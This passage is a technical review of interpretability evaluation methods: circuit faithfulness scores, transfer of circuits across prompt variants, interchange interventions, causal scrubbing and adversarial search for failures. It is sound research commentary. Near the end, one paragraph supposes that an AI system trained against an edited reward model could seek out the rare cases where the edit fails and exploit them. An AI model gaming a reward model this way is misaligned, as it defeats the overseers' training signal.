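| Names | Sutter and colleagues, Pythia 410M | Position of the giver | Close to perfect | Reasonably high | — |
| Entities | Huang and colleagues, Llama2-7B | Attributes of entities | — | 60.1% | — |
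| Text before the instruction | Wu and colleagues, Alpaca 7B | Both price checks | 86% | 83% | 3 points |
| Answer words | Wu and colleagues, Alpaca 7B | Both price checks | 86% | 83% | 3 points |
| Prices and wording | Wu and colleagues, untrained LLaMA-7B | Price checks (control) | Up to 69% | 0% | Up to 69 points |
| Templates | Huang and colleagues, Llama2-7B | Attributes of entities | — | 65.6% | — |
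| Digits as option labels in the base | Muratore and Mathis, gemma-2-2b | Position of the correct answer | — | 45.3 to 49.3% | — |
| Combinations of values | Mueller and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry in addition | Apparent success | Failure | — |
| Combinations of values | Trinley and colleagues, six models | Most recent pronoun | 68 to 99%, if trained on the recency dataset | 0 to 58% | 15 to 99 points |
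| Sets of variables changed together | None of these studies | — | — | — | — |
| Kind of intervention (partly held out) | Muratore and Mathis, gemma-2-2b | State written by a controller | — | 81.7% | — |

Among trained models, only Alpaca has a clear figure for both scores, and its gaps are small. Alpaca's tests changed prices and wording, which are near the weak end of the scale. The two results on new combinations look much worse, but neither has a clearly identified build score.

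None of these studies aligned two variables separately and then changed both at once, taking each new value from a different source input. Alpaca's price task would suit such a test. A researcher could copy the lower-bound check from one prompt and the upper-bound check from another, using alignments trained on only one change at a time.

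## How far circuits transfer to other prompts

Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it and checking whether the output stays close to the full network's. They use this test because a circuit, unlike an aligned algorithm, doesn't have to specify what its components represent, so it gives no predicted answer to check after a swap.

### Scoring and finding a circuit

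For indirect object identification, the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Researchers compute it for the full network, for the circuit, and for an empty circuit, in which every component takes its activations from another prompt. They then normalise the circuit's value as before, so that the empty circuit scores 0 and the full network scores 1. If the logit difference is 3.0 for the full network, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 2.3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (2.3 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.75. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit's logit difference is larger than the full network's, and it is negative if the circuit's is smaller than the empty circuit's.

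Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a common way to find a circuit. For each connection, EAP multiplies the change in activation between a prompt and an altered version of it by the gradient, to estimate how much the output would respond. It averages these estimates over many prompts, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring connections. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. A slower method, E-Act, replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect directly, which in GPT-2 small means testing 32,491 connections.

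### What replaces the other activations

Researchers can replace the activations outside the circuit with zeros, with averages over many prompts, or with activations from a single other prompt, called the donor. Suppose a component's activation is 5 on half of all prompts and 15 on the rest. Replacing it with zero removes the average of 10, which later layers may rely on as a constant. Replacing it with the average keeps that constant, but the component never takes the value 10. A donor supplies 5 or 15, but either may conflict with the rest of the prompt. Each choice is a separate intervention family, and a circuit found or selected with one can fail under another.

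Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a software library called CircuitKIT and use it to score the same circuits in two ways. These are the results for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, with circuits from six discovery methods:

| Discovery method | Faithfulness with activations from an altered prompt | Faithfulness with zeros |
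| --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 |

The three EAP methods tie in one test and differ by 67 points in the other, and CD-T moves from fourth place to first. Both columns use the altered prompt as the floor, so the zero-replacement scores are not measured against an all-zero network. Even so, a faithfulness score means little unless researchers also report which replacement they used.

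### Seven variants of one task

New prompts pose a separate difficulty. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built 32 variants of four tasks. They found a circuit on 600 prompts from each variant and scored it on 200 held-out prompts from the same variant and from others. Each circuit contains 5% of the network's connections.

Seven of the variants belong to indirect object identification. In the ABBA variant, the recipient comes first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), and in BABA, the giver comes first. The two-person variant mixes both orders. The other four insert a filler sentence, replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", use the passive voice, or add a third person. The table gives the faithfulness of EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small, with each circuit's score on its own variant in bold.

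| Found on | Two people | ABBA | BABA | Passive | Three people | Filler | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | **0.73** | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| ABBA | 0.53 | **0.59** | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| BABA | 0.85 | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Passive | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.72 | **0.52** | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Three people | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | **0.56** | 0.72 | 0.61 |
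| Filler | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 | **0.56** | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.56 | **0.83** |

Two measures of transfer loss can disagree. The generalisation gap compares a circuit's score on its own variant with its score on other variants. By this measure, the BABA circuit loses 30 points on ABBA prompts (0.85 to 0.55), while the ABBA circuit loses 7 on BABA prompts (0.59 to 0.52). Rai and colleagues instead compare the transferred circuit with the one found on the target variant. The ABBA circuit scores 0.59 on ABBA prompts, so the BABA circuit falls short by 4 points there. The BABA circuit scores 0.85 on BABA prompts, so the ABBA circuit falls short by 33. The second comparison is fairer because it accounts for how well the discovery method does on the target prompts.

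CircuitKIT's transfer ratio leaves this comparison out. It divides a circuit's faithfulness on a related task by its faithfulness on the original one:

transfer ratio = faithfulness on target / faithfulness on source.

For the BABA circuit on ABBA prompts the ratio is 0.55 / 0.85 = 0.65, and for the ABBA circuit on BABA prompts it is 0.52 / 0.59 = 0.88. The ABBA circuit transfers worse but gets the higher ratio. By default, the library divides raw outputs, such as logit differences, rather than normalised scores. If the network's logit difference is 3.0 on the source prompts and 1.5 on the target prompts, even a circuit that reproduces the network perfectly gets a ratio of 0.5. Seth and colleagues recommend the normalised version for measures that can be negative, but neither version compares the transferred circuit with one found on the target prompts.

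Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across all tasks and three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Both transferred in all nine pairs for the task of completing a repeated sequence, but in only three of the 21 pairs for the indirect object identification task.

A transfer counted as failed if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor, estimated by resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 5.6 points. Some failures were narrow. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the three-person circuit fell 6.4 points short on filler prompts, where the floor was 4.7. The floor also doesn't include the variation from finding the circuit on different prompts.

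Overshooting never counts as failure. One task lists eight objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the eighth box scores 1.22 on questions about the first box, where the circuit found on those questions scores 0.80. This counts as a successful transfer, although 1.22 is slightly further from the network's own score of 1. In the other direction there is a clear failure, with a score of 0.27 against 0.93. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but its table has 0.80.)

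### Circuits that fail on their own prompts

With plain EAP, several GPT-2 circuits score near or below zero on the variant they came from:

| Circuit found with EAP | Score on its own variant | Score on another variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 0.07 | 0.29 (letters) |
| Filler | 0.18 | −0.18 (three people) |
| Three people | −0.85 | −0.03 (two people) |

The three-person circuit explains neither set of prompts, yet its generalisation gap is −82 points, which suggests that it works much better on unfamiliar prompts. Comparing it with the target's own circuit doesn't help either, because that circuit scores −0.85 on three-person prompts. The filler circuit beats that score by 67 points while still doing worse than an empty circuit. The transfer ratio for the two-person circuit on letters would be 0.29 / 0.07, or about 4, even though the circuit recovers only 29% of the behaviour.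 CircuitKIT marks the ratio as invalid when the source score is too close to zero, but how much this helps depends on the threshold.

Rai and colleagues report that 17 of 59 EAP circuits score below 0.3 on their own variant, while all 69 EAP-IG circuits score above 0.3. They advise against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from the worst-affected sets. It is sensible to report a gap only when the circuit reaches a minimum score on the build distribution.

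### Poor discovery or different components

A circuit can transfer poorly either because the discovery method missed important components or included irrelevant ones, or because the network uses different components on different prompts. Rai and colleagues emphasise the second explanation, but their tables contain a good deal of evidence for the first.

On filler prompts, the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.56, while the BABA circuit, with the same number of connections, scores 0.89. The BABA circuit also scores higher on the two-person, passive and three-person variants than the circuit found on each variant. EAP-IG therefore failed to find better circuits of the same size, and some of the apparent differences between variants probably come from poor circuit discovery.

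Comparing discovery methods helps distinguish between the explanations. Each entry below gives the shortfall in points for GPT-2 small, followed in parentheses by the transferred circuit's score and then the local circuit's score.

| Found on | Scored on | EAP-IG | E-Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filler | Two people | 18 (0.55, 0.73) | 0 (0.94, 0.94) |
| ABBA | BABA | 33 (0.52, 0.85) | 40 (0.54, 0.94) |
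| BABA | ABBA | 4 (0.55, 0.59) | −6 (0.93, 0.87) |
| Two people | Letters | 27 (0.56, 0.83) | 28 (0.62, 0.90) |
| Letters | Two people | 13 (0.60, 0.73) | 29 (0.65, 0.94) |

The filler circuit's failure disappears with E-Act, so EAP-IG probably caused it. With E-Act, transfer between the two name orders still fails in one direction, but the BABA circuit scores 0.93 on ABBA and 0.94 on BABA. One small circuit is therefore enough for both orders, even if ABBA prompts don't reveal all of it. This may also explain many of the 86 one-way transfers.

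With both methods, circuits found on prompts with names fail on prompts with letters, and vice versa, though each circuit works well on its own kind of prompt. EAP-IG gives the same result in Llama and Qwen. This is the best evidence in the paper that a network uses different components for variants of one task. The circuits may fail to transfer partly because the letter prompts end in "gave a drink to Person", so the network produces its answer after a different word.

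Low overlap between circuits is weaker evidence. Two EAP-IG circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts share about 73% of their connections. The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred shared between 46% and 65%, compared with 5% for random circuits. Much of the difference between circuits therefore appears even when the variant stays the same. Seth and colleagues give a clearer example. On the same prompts, CD-T's circuit was faithful in both of their tests, yet its top 15 components included none of the attention heads in the published circuit.

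A circuit found on a mixture of two tasks can score well on both, but this doesn't show that the network uses one mechanism for them. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with questions about boxes. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. This circuit was largely the two single-task circuits joined together, with 28% of its connections appearing in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

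The researchers propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores and finding a separate circuit for each group, which narrows the scope of each explanation. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the grouping separated the two variants without using their labels, although the researchers set the number of groups themselves for these tests. The groups' circuits then showed a clear division between the variants in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than chance.

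### Removing unstable components

If poor discovery causes poor transfer, removing components that depend on accidents of the sample should help. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this by repeating discovery on random parts of the build set:

1. Delete each example with probability p.
2. Run the discovery method on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the method selects each component.
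4. Keep a component if a statistical test shows that its selection rate is above a threshold t, such as 95%.

The guarantee comes from a short argument. Suppose someone changes r examples in the build set. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes every changed example, and what remains is the same as before. The change can therefore move a component's selection rate by at most 1 − pʳ. A rate above t stays above one half if t − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, which gives

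r = log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down.

For image models, with p = 0.6 and t = 0.95, r is 1. One changed image can lower a component's selection rate from 95% to 55% but can't reverse the majority. The paper describes the whole circuit as provably unchanged, which is stronger than its proof supports, because a component at 55% no longer reaches the threshold and repeating the procedure on the edited images could leave it out.

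For GPT-2 small, p goes up to 0.99 and r up to 59. At p = 0.99, a random sample of the 100 build prompts that Anani and colleagues describe contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of samples are empty. A component can reach a 95% selection rate only if the method also selects it on most of the empty samples, so the guarantee depends on how the method handles them.

The guarantee concerns small edits to the build set, so no value of r covers a new template. The evidence on shifted data comes from experiments. The table gives each circuit's accuracy, with the share of components or connections it keeps in parentheses. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, and the shifted language prompts contain distracting text.

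| Test data | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 (70%) | 0.95 (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 (40%) | 0.94 (34%) |
| Indirect object, original prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 (30%) | 1.00 (13%) |
| Indirect object, shifted prompts | 0.98 | 0.99 (80%) | 1.00 (49%) |
| Harder indirect object, shifted prompts | 0.79 | 0.85 (30%) | 0.91 (30%) |
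| Later year, shifted prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 (4%) | 1.00 (0.8%) |

The circuit's accuracy of 0.94 can't measure faithfulness when the network's own accuracy is 0.07. The researchers test each image circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The image results show that certification selects components that favour the right class, but not that the circuit reproduces what the network does.

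The language results are closer to a transfer test, but they have less room for improvement. The certified circuit needs almost four times as many connections to reach its best accuracy on shifted indirect object prompts as on the original ones. Size matters because any large enough circuit transfers, as the full network does with a faithfulness of 1 on every variant. Anani and colleagues also chose the circuit size, p and t that gave the best accuracy on each language test. With 100 test prompts, choosing the best of many settings could account for some or all of the 6-point gain on the harder prompts.

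The reductions in size are more convincing. On the task of completing a range of years with a later year, certification removes 80% of the connections without lowering accuracy on shifted prompts. Those connections were evidently not needed for the right answer, which supports the view that ordinary discovery includes irrelevant components. This result doesn't rule out different mechanisms for other prompts.

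### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

A discovery method may also find a good circuit that the researcher then rejects because another has a higher faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, measuring each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the network's on 100 validation prompts. They then measured how often each circuit gave the network's answer on 100 held-out prompts, with activations outside the circuit taken from donor prompts. For the task with years, they counted any later year as correct. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness does worse on the held-out prompts.

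The table covers circuits that four discovery methods found on four language tasks. The figure in parentheses is the average loss, in points, of held-out performance among misranked pairs.

| Discovery method | Faithfulness with donor activations | Faithfulness with means | Faithfulness with zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
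| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

With donor activations, the losses are small. A difference of one point on 100 prompts is about one answer, and the researchers set no minimum difference, so sampling error probably accounts for many of these misrankings. The losses with zeros can be much larger. In a separate experiment, the researchers took a known circuit for the task with years and randomly replaced parts of it. Faithfulness with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points, compared with 4.4% and 1.2 points for donor activations.

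However, the held-out measure always uses donor activations. A circuit that does well with zeros but badly with donor activations counts as misranked, though the result could equally reflect a failure to transfer between kinds of replacement. The held-out prompts also use the same templates, so the misranking rates don't measure transfer to new phrasings.

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the replaced activations, which change the inputs to the circuit's own components. They kept the circuits in 100 misranked pairs fixed and restored some of the network's original activations outside them. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both the validation and the held-out prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough.

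The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so it would probably overturn some correct rankings too, and the 96 would be easier to interpret if we knew how often that happens. The restored activations may also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself. But the result shows that a few outside inputs can determine which circuit looks better. When a circuit scores badly on new prompts, researchers should therefore try another replacement before concluding that the discovery method failed or that the network uses different components.

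## Choosing interventions that separate rival explanations

An explanation can pass a test on new prompts because it is right or because the test doesn't rule out wrong explanations. A family of interventions is a demanding test if plausible rival explanations predict different outputs for those interventions. New names and templates help only if they make those predictions differ.

Hierarchical equality is a case where novelty adds nothing. Suppose a researcher claims that a site in the network, meaning some set of neurons or directions, carries B1 (whether x1 = x2), but the site really carries the final answer (whether B1 = B2, where B2 is whether x3 = x4). If the claim were true, a swap at that site would make the network compare the source's B1 with the base's B2. Instead, the network outputs the source's answer, which compares the source's B1 with the source's B2. The predicted and actual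 outputs agree if base and source have the same B2, and are opposite if they don't. The claim's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) therefore equals the share of pairs that match on B2, so it is 90% if 90% of pairs match and 0% if none do.

A high m is easy to produce by accident. If the experimenter draws each object independently from 20 possibilities, x3 = x4 on one input in 20, so m = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. A held-out set with 20 new objects has the same m, so the false claim scores 90.5% on both sets and the generalisation gap is zero.

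### Pairs on which rivals disagree

The site might also carry B2, or have no effect on the output. The table shows the claim's IIA in each case, for pairs that agree or differ on the two variables.

| Base and source | Share of random pairs | Site carries B1, as claimed | Site carries the final answer | Site carries B2 | Site has no effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same B1, same B2 | 81.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
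| Same B1, different B2 | 8.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Different B1, same B2 | 8.6% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Different B1, different B2 | 0.9% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All random pairs | 100% | 100% | 90.5% | 82.8% | 90.5% |
| Equal numbers of each kind | – | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

More than four fifths of random pairs can't count against any of these explanations. None of the four kinds of pair excludes all three rivals by itself, but any two kinds in which the base and source differ exclude them all together. The hand-worked swap at the start used a base and source that differ on both variables. Its success ruled out a site that carries the final answer and a site that has no effect, but not one that carries B2.

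With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the average shows that the claim is false but not which rival is right, since all three rivals give 50%. Geiger and colleagues found scores of about 0.50 in the third layer of their hierarchical equality network, on data that balanced the two answers. A layer that carries the final answer and an alignment with no effect would both probably score about 0.50. Separate scores for the four kinds of pair would distinguish these possibilities.

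Researchers can check how well a family of interventions separates two explanations before they run the network. Let d be the share of swaps on which the two explanations predict different outputs. If one explanation is exactly right, the other scores 1 − d. Computing d requires only the two high-level models and their alignments. In the example with 20 objects, d is 0.095 for B1 against the final answer, so only about 48 of 500 random pairs help distinguish them. If researchers select only pairs on which the explanations disagree, all 500 do.

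Some rival explanations can be separated only by swapping part of a site. Suppose the site stores the objects x1 and x2 side by side, with no record of whether they match. Swapping the whole site then has the same effect as swapping B1, whichever inputs the researcher chooses. But if the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (C, C, B, B), swapping only x1 puts C next to A, so the two no longer match and the answer changes from True to False. A site that stores only B1 has no separate part that holds x1. Geiger and colleagues ran this kind of test when they searched inside BERT's apparent entailment variable. Other rival explanations predict the same result for every possible swap, so no choice of base and source can separate them.

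### Joint and chained swaps

A joint swap sets several variables at once, each from its own source. If B1 comes from one source and B2 from another, the algorithm's answer depends only on the sources. An experimenter can therefore keep the sources fixed and try many bases. If the model's answer changes with the base, information is reaching the output by a route the explanation leaves out.

Joint swaps can also expose redundant copies. Suppose a network computes its answer at three separate sites and outputs the majority. Swapping one site never changes the output, because the other two still form a majority. An explanation in which all three sites are irrelevant is therefore 100% accurate on single-site swaps. But if two sites are swapped in from a source input with a different answer, the network outputs the source's answer, and the explanation's prediction is wrong every time.

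The number of combinations grows quickly. Three variables have 7 non-empty subsets, and ten have 1,023, so researchers usually have to sample them.

In a chained swap, the source run itself contains a swap. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention and allow chains of any length. Consider an algorithm that adds three numbers by computing S = X + Y and then T = S + Z. Suppose the network has sites for S and T but also keeps a hidden copy of X + Y. It computes T from the copy and outputs T + S − copy. On ordinary inputs, S and the copy cancel, so the network gives the right total.

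| Intervention | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy S from (5, 5, 1) into the run on (2, 3, 4) | 14 | 9 + 10 − 5 = 14 |
| Copy T from (2, 3, 4) into the run on (1, 1, 1) | 9 | 9 + 2 − 2 = 9 |
| Joint: copy S from (5, 5, 1) and T from (2, 3, 4) into the run on (1, 1, 1) | 9 | 9 + 10 − 2 = 17 |
| Chained: copy S from (5, 5, 1) into the run on (2, 3, 4), then copy the resulting T into the run on (1, 1, 1) | 14 | 9 + 2 − 2 = 9 |

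Both single swaps succeed for any numbers, even though T does not depend on S in this network. The joint swap reveals an error, and the chained swap locates it, because T is still 9 after S changes. IIA compares only final answers, so chaining is useful for checking an intermediate step. However, chaining combines more runs than a single swap, which makes unnatural activations more likely.

### Swaps that should change nothing

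An explanation also implies that many swaps should leave the output alone. RAVEL uses swaps like this to check that a city's other attributes stay the same. Lawrence Chan and co-authors built a complete test from them in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which comes from an AI safety laboratory. The procedure is:

1. Draw a reference input at random, and work out the value of each variable in the explanation.
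2. Start at the output. For each relevant component that feeds into it, draw a random input on which that component's variable has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the components that the explanation calls irrelevant, use activations from any random input.
4. Work backwards through each relevant component in the same way, with its newly drawn input as the reference.
5. Run the network with all these replacements, average the loss over many runs, and compare it with the unedited network's loss.

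Suppose the reference input to the four-neuron network is (A, A, B, C), so B1 is True and B2 is False. Taking the first two neurons' values from (C, C, A, B) gives 0 and 0, and taking the other two from (B, C, C, A) gives 2 and 0. Then z = 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the network still answers False.

Swaps that preserve B1 cannot by themselves reveal that a site has no effect, as the two "same B1" rows in the earlier table show. Causal scrubbing can reveal this because it also replaces everything else. If the site has no effect, information about B1 must reach the output through components labeled irrelevant in the explanation, and the random replacements remove that information.

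The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* turns the result into a percentage:

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − network's loss).

The random loss is the network's loss after shuffling the correct labels, so that they no longer correspond to its outputs.

Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses balances. In this explanation, two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Adding an account of how the first two heads get their information recovered 88% of the loss. Adding one for the third head instead recovered 84%, and including both recovered 72%. The score falls because a more specific explanation permits more replacements, and the most specific version combines up to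 51 different inputs in one run.

Even the 72% result corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the loss of about 0.57 that a model would get by ignoring the string and always giving the base rate. The percentage looks high because it is measured against the loss with shuffled labels, which is very high for a confident network.

The second test was on induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. A simple explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the loss. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by revising the explanation to let the model match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allow information to flow through more paths, and treat three heads as special cases. They used the score to guide these revisions, so the 86% is not a held-out result.

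Causal scrubbing can't tell a detector for one feature from a detector for another if the two features always occur together in the data set. It would also give a score of 100% to an explanation claiming that every component stores the entire input, because that explanation permits replacement only with an identical input. And because causal scrubbing compares average losses, it can miss errors that cancel. If the network's losses on two prompts are 1 and 3, and scrubbing changes them to 3 and 1, the measured recovery is perfect although both predictions have changed. The reason given in the appendix for using averages is that matching the full distribution would require explaining the network's noise.

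Cancellation can occur when a network has components that suppress a rule of thumb when it would mislead. If the rule always works on the test data, those components only hurt performance there. An explanation that omits them gets an undeserved increase in score, which can offset the loss from other omissions. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever this changes the scrubbed result most. The adversary could then restore the omitted components and lower the score.

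In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, described the work's main contribution as negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability. He thinks few researchers adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter reported that explanations of a small network trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well, so a demanding test does not reject every explanation. But researchers have little incentive to choose a demanding test if others accept easier ones.

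### Searching for failures

The families above require someone to think of a rival first, but a search can find failures that nobody predicted. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) combines 1,000 prompts with 1,000 donor prompts for each of three published circuits and examines the worst of the resulting million pairs. Two of the circuits explain how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects and completes a range of years. The third explains how a four-layer model predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

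They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the circuit and the full network give the same output probabilities and grows as the circuit gives less probability to words to which the full network gives high probability. They also sampled a million pairs under the original studies' stricter rules, which require the prompt and donor to share most of their content.

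| Task | Donor prompts | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | Same place and object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Function parameters | Only parameter names differ | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Function parameters | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | Same event and century | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Later year | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

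In the indirect-object task, the choice of donors matters more than the search. The average pair with an unrestricted donor has a higher divergence than 99.9% of the pairs with matched donors. Unrestricted donors are a fair test because the explanation by Kevin Wang and co-authors doesn't use the place or the object. If components outside the circuit carry nothing relevant, a donor with a different place or object should make no difference. The rival explanation is that these components affect the answer and that matched donors make this harder to detect.

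The circuit's output can diverge sharply from the network's even when both have the same most likely answer, as they did on all ten of the worst pairs for years. These pairs combine a late year in the prompt with an early one in the donor, such as 1694 and 1601. There are 5 permitted endings after 94 and 98 after 01. If the network spread its probability evenly over the permitted endings, the divergence between the two distributions would be log(98/5) ≈ 3.0, compared with log(98/79) ≈ 0.2 for a prompt year ending in 20. The worst cases are therefore predictable, and they involve lost confidence more than a different mechanism.

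The indirect object failures are more serious. On eight of the ten worst pairs with unrestricted donors, the circuit's top answer was "them", while the network's was the correct name. The researchers noticed that many of the worst prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The list is weak evidence for this because its ten pairs use only six different prompts, three of them about a basketball. In all ten pairs, the recipient has a typically female name and the names in the donor prompt are typically male, so the components might carry information about gender instead.

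The matched donors provide better evidence for the romantic pattern. Their ten worst pairs use ten different prompts, and seven involve a kiss or a necklace, which are only two of the eight objects in the data set. Some of those prompts name two men, so gender is a less likely explanation. On all ten, the circuit repeats the giver's name, which is the mistake the explanation's mechanism is supposed to prevent.

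For function parameters, seven of the ten worst pairs have the same donor, which contains a parameter named "file". The circuit's top answer on all seven is "file", even though the word does not appear in the prompt. The researchers could not confirm a general explanation for the failures on this task.

### Mean, worst family and full breakdown

Geiger and colleagues' general definition of approximate abstraction allows a choice of statistics, including the mean and the worst case. The mean is the most stable of the common choices, but in the example with 20 objects, a claim that fails completely whenever B2 differs still has a mean of 90.5%. Reporting the worst family's score, which is 0% here, makes the problem obvious and prevents researchers from improving the score by adding easy families.

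The worst family's score is biased downwards, however, if there are many small families. Suppose an explanation has a true IIA of 90% on each of 20 families, and researchers test 25 pairs from each. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 78% on average, just by chance. Researchers should test the worst family on fresh pairs before treating it as a real weakness. They should also define the families before seeing the results, because otherwise someone can group the failures into one family and report a score of 0%.

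The most informative option is to report the success rate for every family, along with the number of pairs in each. This shows whether a 90% mean comes from 90% success on every family or from 100% on nine families and 0% on one. Readers can also recalculate the mean with weights that suit their purpose. If a paper has room for only two numbers, the mean and the success rate on the worst family after retesting are a reasonable choice.

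### How much one failure should count

Any explanation simpler than the network will leave something out, so a long enough search will probably find a failure. This is a good reason not to reject an explanation because of its single worst pair. The reason is weaker if researchers also measure how often failures occur and whether the failures share a cause.

Random sampling can put an upper bound on the failure rate. If n independent random pairs contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.3% for 1,000 pairs. For graded scores, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a similar result for percentiles. With 1,049 independent pairs, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. Their million unrestricted pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 donors, so they conservatively count the pairs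 as 1,000 samples, which lowers the probability to about 93%. These results place no limit on the maximum score. If one pair in 10,000 fails, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including a failure.

Researchers can test whether failures are systematic by building a new intervention family around the suspected pattern. For the romantic pattern, they could draw 200 fresh prompts about a kiss and 200 about a drink, with everything else the same. If the circuit failed on 30% of the first set and 5% of the second, the difference would be 25 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way. That would be strong evidence that something outside the circuit responds to the object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped their pairs by object and place and found large differences in the highest percentiles, but they used the same sample in which they had first noticed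 the pattern.

A failure can be rare and still systematic. The "file" donor accounts for only one pair in 1,000, yet it produces the same mistake with several unrelated prompts, which suggests a specific missing component. A rare failure that disappears when the researcher changes one irrelevant word provides little evidence about the explanation.

Random prompts also give the wrong weights if someone or something is selecting for failures. For example, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider editing a reward model, which scores another AI system's behaviour during training. That system might find the few situations in which the edit fails, and training could then make those situations common. They acknowledge that this is speculative. For such a use, however, an explanation's performance on its worst family matters more than its average performance.

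## Keeping the test set out of the explanation

A wrong explanation can pass a demanding test if the researcher has used the test's results to shape it. Even an honest researcher can do this, because a typical study involves dozens of choices, and the easiest way to make each one is to see which option scores best on the test.

### How test results leak in

Test data usually get into an explanation in one of these ways:

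- The researcher chooses a layer, token position, subspace size, random seed or high-level model by its test score. RAVEL and the study of price comparisons in Alpaca both reported the best score over many sites.
- The build and test sets share names or templates, as they do in an ordinary random split.
- The researcher drops awkward examples after seeing the results.
- The researcher revises the explanation after each failure and retests it on the same intervention family. Redwood Research revised its induction explanation in this way.

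Dropping examples after seeing the results can inflate the score, even when the reason seems sound. Suppose 12 of 64 swaps fail, and the researcher notices that six of the failures involve names that the model splits into two tokens. Removing those six raises the IIA from 52/64, or 81%, to 52/58, or 90%. Excluding split names may be reasonable, but applying the rule to every example would probably remove some successes too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines automatic scores for explanations of neurons, set a plan before extending a pilot from 40 neurons to 400. The plan allowed no exclusions and no later choice of scoring rubric.

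### The best of 320 useless sites

A model with 32 layers and a prompt with ten candidate positions give 320 sites to search. Suppose that none of them carries the variable, and that each swap gives the predicted answer half the time by chance. On 64 test pairs, the standard deviation of one site's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 64) = 0.0625,

or 6.25 points. The highest of 320 independent scores will be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, so the best site can expect to score

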